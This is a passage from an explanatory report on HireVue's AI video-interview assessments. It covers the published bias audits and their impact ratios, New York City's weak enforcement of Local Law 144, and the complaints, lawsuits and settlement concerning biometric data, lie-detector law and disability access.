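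The audit covers only sex, race and combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which collected 116 of these audits, points out that the law requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum.

### The pass rates DCI found

HireVue (2023) says it hired DCI Consulting Group in January 2023 and promises to put the audit results on its website. The first audit, DCI's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), appears on the website of the drug company Pfizer. It covers ten assessments for interns and new graduates and uses data from several employers' applicants nationwide in 2021 and 2022. It reports results only for the lower cutoff, between the bottom and middle tiers, because Pfizer uses that one. Four of the 135 impact ratios in its tables are below 0.8, all for groups of fewer than 150 people. The lowest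 is 0.75, for Black men on safety and compliance.

The retailer Burlington posted the next audit, DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024), which also covers eight other assessments and reports ratios at both cutoffs. At the lower cutoff, 1 of 124 ratios is below 0.8. At the higher cutoff, which separates the top tier from everyone else, 23 of 123 are below 0.8.

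The largest group with a low ratio is Black applicants scored for agreeableness, a personality trait. Of 7,009 Black applicants, 25% reached the top tier, compared with 36% of 5,216 Hispanic applicants, the group with the highest rate. Dividing 0.25 by 0.36 gives 0.69, and the audit's own figure is 0.70. Some other groups had acceptable ratios at the lower cutoff and poor ones at the higher:

| Assessment | Group | Applicants (higher cutoff) | Ratio, lower cutoff | Ratio, higher cutoff |
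|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to learn | Black applicants | 808 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Willingness to learn | Asian men | 608 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Communication | Asian men | 585 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Communication | Black men | 322 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Drive for results | Asian men | 557 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Relationship building | Asian applicants | 238 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The relationship building assessment accounts for nine of the 23 low ratios, partly because its comparison groups were very small. For the ratios by race, the comparison group was 71 applicants of two or more races, 69% of whom reached the top tier. If the comparison group were instead Black applicants, 60% of whom reached the top tier, the ratio for White applicants would rise from 0.74 to about 0.85, but the ratio for Asian applicants would still be only about 0.70.

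These audits are somewhat reassuring for an employer that uses HireVue only to screen out the bottom tier, but one that interviews only the top tier has good reason to check its own numbers.

### What pooled data can hide

DCI Consulting Group calculated the ratios between groups' pass rates separately for each employer's use of an assessment, because employers' jobs and applicants differ too much to treat as one group. It then averaged the ratios using a geometric mean. DCI therefore warns that readers can't calculate the pooled ratios from the pooled pass rates. On willingness to learn, for example, 32% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants reached the top tier. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.80, but the pooled ratio is 0.74.

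In the adaptability results, half of the 16 men of two or more races passed at the lower cutoff, compared with 79% of White women, the comparison group. Yet the men's ratio is 1.67, as if they had passed far more often than White women. These men probably applied to an employer where White women did badly. If all 16 applied to the same employer, only about 30% of White women passed there.

Averaging can also hide a problem at a single employer. If a group's ratio is 0.60 at one company and 1.20 at another, the pooled ratio is √(0.60 × 1.20), or 0.85, and both companies could post that figure.

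DCI leaves a group out of an employer's figures unless at least three members passed and at least three failed, which may remove some of the worst results. If only two of 50 Black applicants passed an assessment, the 4% pass rate would be alarming, but it would not enter the average. DCI also leaves out any group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. Neither audit has results for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander applicants.

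The choice of comparison group also affects the ratios. The law's formula uses the group with the highest pass rate, but DCI also needed a group that appeared at enough employers. For adaptability at the lower cutoff, it chose Asian applicants, 81% of whom passed, although 85% of Black applicants did. Applicants of two or more races had a ratio of 0.82, which would be roughly 0.79 if they were compared with Black applicants.

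Missing data also makes the audit results less certain. In the 2024 agreeableness results, DCI had no gender for 3,636 applicants, about 16%. Gerchick and colleagues found that, across the audits they collected, including the missing applicants could often turn an acceptable ratio into a violation of the four-fifths rule.

Both HireVue audits also test each score separately. An employer may rank candidates on an overall result that combines several scores, but neither audit gives a ratio for that result. In a footnote to both audits, DCI says that a number of the law's requirements don't match current practice in measuring adverse impact, and that it followed them only to comply.

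The 2024 audit seems to be the latest public audit of HireVue, although an employer still using the tool in New York would need a newer one. Both old and new audits are hard to trace. Gerchick and colleagues know of no public collection kept by the city, and they noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it couldn't catch employers that had ignored the law.

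The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article on DCI's own blog, that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the comptroller's 17 cases.

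The department's approach may have changed since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026, and the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use.

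## What have complaints, lawsuits and laws changed?

No court has found that HireVue broke the law, and no regulator is known to have penalized it. The company has reached one settlement, for $3.75 million, over older models that allegedly analyzed faces or voices. Two open questions matter more to its present business: whether disabled candidates can use the software on equal terms, and whether a vendor is liable when an employer rejects someone.

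### EPIC's complaint to the FTC

The privacy group EPIC filed its complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on November 6, 2019, two weeks after the Washington Post's investigation. EPIC accused HireVue of deceptive and unfair business practices, which the FTC can act against.

The deception claim rested on HireVue's statement that it "does not use facial recognition technology". HireVue also said that it analyzed facial expressions and movements. EPIC relied on the FTC's own definition of facial recognition, which includes software that merely detects the geometry of a face or predicts emotion from it. The denial may well have been true in HireVue's narrower sense of the term, but a candidate who saw only that statement could reasonably have concluded that the software did not analyze faces.

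Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. EPIC argued that secret scoring deprived candidates of privacy and jobs, and that they couldn't avoid it because over 700 employers used HireVue and offered no way to opt out. On benefits, it said that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for "secret, unproven algorithms", which were in some cases secret even to the company, when other ways of evaluating candidates were available.

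The argument that candidates couldn't avoid the test seems the strongest, since people who need a job can't easily choose an employer with a different one. That argument would be harder to make today, because HireVue now asks for consent and lets candidates choose a human rater. The charge that the scoring was unproven was also stronger in 2019, before HireVue's researchers had published their results on job performance.

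EPIC also accused HireVue of violating AI principles set by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and endorsed by the United States. This could only have been a supporting argument, because the FTC Act allows the commission to consider public policy but not to make it the main basis for calling a practice unfair.

The FTC seems never to have acted publicly on the complaint, and EPIC mentions no response in its own account of the case. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the commission may have looked into HireVue and dropped the matter.

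HireVue stopped putting visual analysis into new models four months after EPIC filed its complaint. In a letter to New York City's regulators, HireVue (2022) attributed the decision to research and "stakeholder feedback", and said that language analysis had improved to the point where nonverbal data added no accuracy. That is consistent with its chief data scientist's report that nonverbal data contributed very little, but the timing suggests that the criticism also contributed to the decision.

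### What the two Illinois laws require

Illinois has two laws that matter for AI-scored video interviews. They differ most in whom they bind and who can enforce them.

Since January 2020, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required employers to tell applicants before using AI to analyze their recorded interviews, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Employers can share the videos only with people whose expertise or technology is needed to evaluate the applicants, and must delete a video within 30 days of an applicant's request. Since 2022, employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The act sets no penalties and doesn't expressly let applicants sue.

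The 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) poses a much greater legal risk to a vendor. It generally applies to private companies and covers identifiers such as fingerprints and scans of "face geometry". A company must publish a policy on how long it keeps such data and when it destroys them. It must get written consent before collecting the data, can't sell or otherwise profit from them, and generally can't disclose them without permission. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

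Illinois amended BIPA in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. That helps companies whose workers scan a finger at every shift more than HireVue, whose candidates may record only one interview. The amendment also accepts electronic signatures as written consent, according to the law firm Milberg's article on another biometric case, *Final Approval Given to Truckers’ $4.25M Lytx BIPA Settlement*. This helps HireVue, which gets consent on a screen.

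### Deyerler v. HireVue

An Illinois resident sued HireVue under BIPA in state court on January 27, 2022, and sought to represent "thousands" of others, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The case moved to federal court and soon had six plaintiffs. They alleged that HireVue had scanned their faces without consent and had published no policy on keeping the data.

HireVue argued that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had not collected visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). It also made broader legal arguments, and Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected or postponed nearly all of them on February 26, 2024.

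HireVue's most important argument was that the video interview act dealt specifically with AI analysis of job interviews and should therefore displace the more general BIPA. If the judge had agreed, the plaintiffs would have had only a law that binds employers and gives applicants no clear right to sue. But he held that the two laws can apply together. He found no sign in the later act that legislators meant to repeal any part of BIPA or limit the right to sue under it, and he held that differences between the rules on consent, retention and disclosure didn't make the laws incompatible.

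HireVue also argued that an Illinois court had no power over a company based in Utah. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois disagreed, because HireVue had knowingly contracted with a Chicago health insurer that then used HireVue's AI software to interview one of the plaintiffs. HireVue also invoked BIPA's exemption for financial institutions. It argued that the insurers using its software were exempt, and that regulating the software would in effect regulate them. Judge Daniel called this argument "apparently novel" and said it depended on facts that he couldn't decide yet.

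The judge dismissed only the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data. He reasoned that employers' payments for software didn't show that HireVue had sold or traded anyone's face scan.

Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* described the decision as creating "new legal hurdles" for employers. The ruling was significant for how the laws fit together, but it did not establish what HireVue's software did, because the judge had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true when deciding whether it stated a valid claim. He also had to set aside the former executive's sworn statement that only one of the six plaintiffs had taken an AI-scored interview.

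The plaintiffs later amended their complaint again, and Judge Daniel refused to dismiss that version in November 2025. The parties jointly ended the federal case on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). Three plaintiffs remained by then.

### The $3.75 million settlement

The dispute seems to have moved to a state court in Lake County, north of Chicago. Open Class Actions reported that the court gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement of BIPA claims against HireVue on June 25, 2026. The settlement covers interviews going back to January 27, 2017, exactly five years before the first *Deyerler* complaint, which matches BIPA's five-year time limit for suing. It also has three class representatives, the same number as the plaintiffs who dropped the federal case. These details make it very likely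 that the settlement resolves the *Deyerler* claims.

HireVue admitted no wrongdoing, and it denies that it ever collected or possessed biometric data covered by BIPA. The settlement covers only people who were physically in Illinois during an interview that used one of the disputed models, so most people who have recorded a HireVue video there probably don't qualify. The settlement administrator emailed notices to likely class members identified from HireVue's records. Others needed their original invitation or confirmation email to make a claim, and few people are likely to have kept one from 2017.

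The estimated payment was about $150 per person, or 15% of what BIPA allows for one negligent violation. The lawyers could ask for up to a third of the fund, and the three representatives could ask for $6,000 each. If the court granted both requests in full, about $2.48 million would be left, enough to pay $150 to roughly 16,500 people before administrative costs. The settlement seems an affordable way for a company with over 1,000 corporate customers to end a case about retired models.

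The court scheduled the final approval hearing for October 28, 2026. It is unclear whether the judge approved the settlement then.

### CVS and the lie detector law

In Massachusetts, Brendan Baker sued CVS, but not HireVue, over a HireVue interview he had recorded when applying for a job at the pharmacy chain. He argued that the interview was an illegal lie detector test.

Massachusetts bans employers from making a lie detector test a condition of employment and requires job applications to carry a notice that says so. The law covers polygraphs and any other device or written examination whose results someone uses for the purpose of "purporting to assist in" detecting deception or judging a person's honesty. A test can therefore fall under the law even if it can't detect lies.

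Baker said the interview included questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" and that software analyzed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice. According to his complaint, the resulting score reflected traits such as integrity and honor. He also said CVS had left out the required notice.

Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the case in February 2024, and CVS settled privately later that year. No court decided whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector. Dropping facial analysis may not remove the legal risk, because the law's definition of a lie detector includes written examinations. An honesty score based only on a transcript could arguably still count, but an adaptability score probably wouldn't.

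### D.K.'s disability complaint

The most serious complaint about HireVue's current technology came in March 2025. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, filed it on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax. The ACLU filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

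D.K. had worked five tax seasons at Intuit and received a bonus each year. In the last three, she helped a team of about 400 tax associates with questions they couldn't answer. Her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion to seasonal manager, and in June 2024 Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview. The year before, she had warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants.

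The interview questions were spoken. D.K. requested captions typed live by a trained person, and Intuit told her to turn on the subtitles in HireVue's software instead. When she started the interview, she found no such option, according to the ACLU. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included around a dozen video questions.

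Intuit rejected D.K. in August. An email the next month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". Its return address and generic language led her to believe that HireVue's software had written it.

The ACLU's main arguments are that Intuit and HireVue denied D.K. equal access to the interview, and that automatic speech recognition was likely to transcribe her speech incorrectly because of her deaf accent, so HireVue's model would have scored an inaccurate transcript. The ACLU also argues that poorer recognition of Indigenous speakers could have affected D.K., who is Pawnee.

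Jeremy Friedman, HireVue's chief executive, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also denied the allegations and said it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations.

If Friedman is right, the argument about scoring fails in this case, however badly speech recognition handles deaf accents in general. But his answer doesn't rebut the argument about captions, because a candidate who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether software or a recruiter judges the answers. His statement also leaves open who or what wrote the feedback email.

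D.K. had some reason to suspect the technology. Earlier in her time at Intuit, different software had checked how closely she followed scripts on customer calls, and it gave her lower scores because it misrecognized her speech. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat. This shows Intuit knew about the general problem, but it isn't evidence about HireVue's software.

There is no public sign that the agencies have reached a decision. Public Justice, D.K.'s co-counsel, describes the complaint on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, but mentions no ruling or settlement. This is only weak evidence that the case is undecided, because the EEOC can't make such complaints public itself. According to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, the agencies can investigate, try to broker an agreement, or issue a letter that allows D.K. to sue.

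Federal enforcement has also weakened. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump took office in 2025, though the underlying laws still apply. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal claim that arises from adverse impact. The order is more likely to affect D.K.'s federal race claim, which is based on disparate impact, than her claim about captions, which isn't.

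### What HireVue wanted from New York City

HireVue tried to influence the rules for Local Law 144 before New York City began enforcing it. In its October 2022 letter, the company supported "well-designed legislation" in principle but criticized the city's first draft as too uniform. It made several requests, some of which match the rules the city adopted in April 2023.

| HireVue's position | Final rules |
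|---|---|
| Define the audit criteria clearly | Set formulas for impact ratios, but no minimum ratio |
| Focus on audits during design and development | Allow test data only if there are too few data from real use |
| Let customers rely on an audit of the vendor's tool | Allow shared audits if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool |
| Set a minimum sample size | Set none, but let auditors leave out groups that make up under 2% of the data |

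The final rules gave HireVue a useful part of what it wanted. It had complained that an employer couldn't audit a tool before using it, because no applicants had yet taken the test. The rules let an employer new to a tool rely on data from other employers. They also made it practical for a vendor to commission one audit for many customers, as HireVue did with DCI. Other companies commented on the draft rules too, so HireVue can't take sole credit for these changes.

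HireVue's case for focusing on the design stage was weaker. It pointed out that its models are "locked" and don't change as new candidates use them. But auditors can't know before release which cutoff each customer will use, and almost all of the low impact ratios in DCI's 2024 audit appeared only at the higher cutoff. HireVue accepted that someone should keep monitoring the model after release but didn't want customers to need another outside audit.

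HireVue also objected to publishing the results without regard to the audience, since most laypeople "do not have sufficient knowledge to interpret statistical tables". The concern was reasonable because DCI's pooled ratios are easy to misread. But if employers had kept the tables private, applicants and researchers would not have seen the low ratios.

### Can a vendor be liable for a rejection?

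Most of the new rules are aimed at employers. New York City's law requires the employer to have an audit, even if the vendor pays for it. An Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect. These laws affect HireVue mainly through its customers, who may demand audits or stop using the scores.

In 2024 Colorado went further and passed a law requiring both developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including in hiring. The law would have applied directly to HireVue, but the legislature delayed it before it took effect and has since rewritten it. The 2024 version is therefore no longer a reliable guide to a vendor's duties.

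The more important development for HireVue may be *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a large vendor of human resources software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of those employers because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of screening and rejecting applicants. She rejected his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency because he hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. In May 2025, she let the age claims proceed nationwide on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. She did not find in either decision that Workday's software discriminates.

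The ACLU uses both theories against HireVue. It also calls HireVue an indirect employer and argues that, under Colorado law, the company aided and abetted Intuit's discrimination. Judge Lin's reasoning supports the agent theory, but it doesn't bind Colorado's agency or courts elsewhere.

How well that theory fits HireVue depends on how a customer uses the software. If an employer automatically rejects everyone in the lowest tier, HireVue's model does much of the screening, and the company closely resembles the agent Judge Lin described, even though the employer set the threshold. An employer that buys only the video platform has delegated much less of the screening. If Intuit's recruiters watched D.K.'s answers and judged them without a score, it would be hard to hold HireVue liable for screening her out, though it might still be liable for the missing subtitles.
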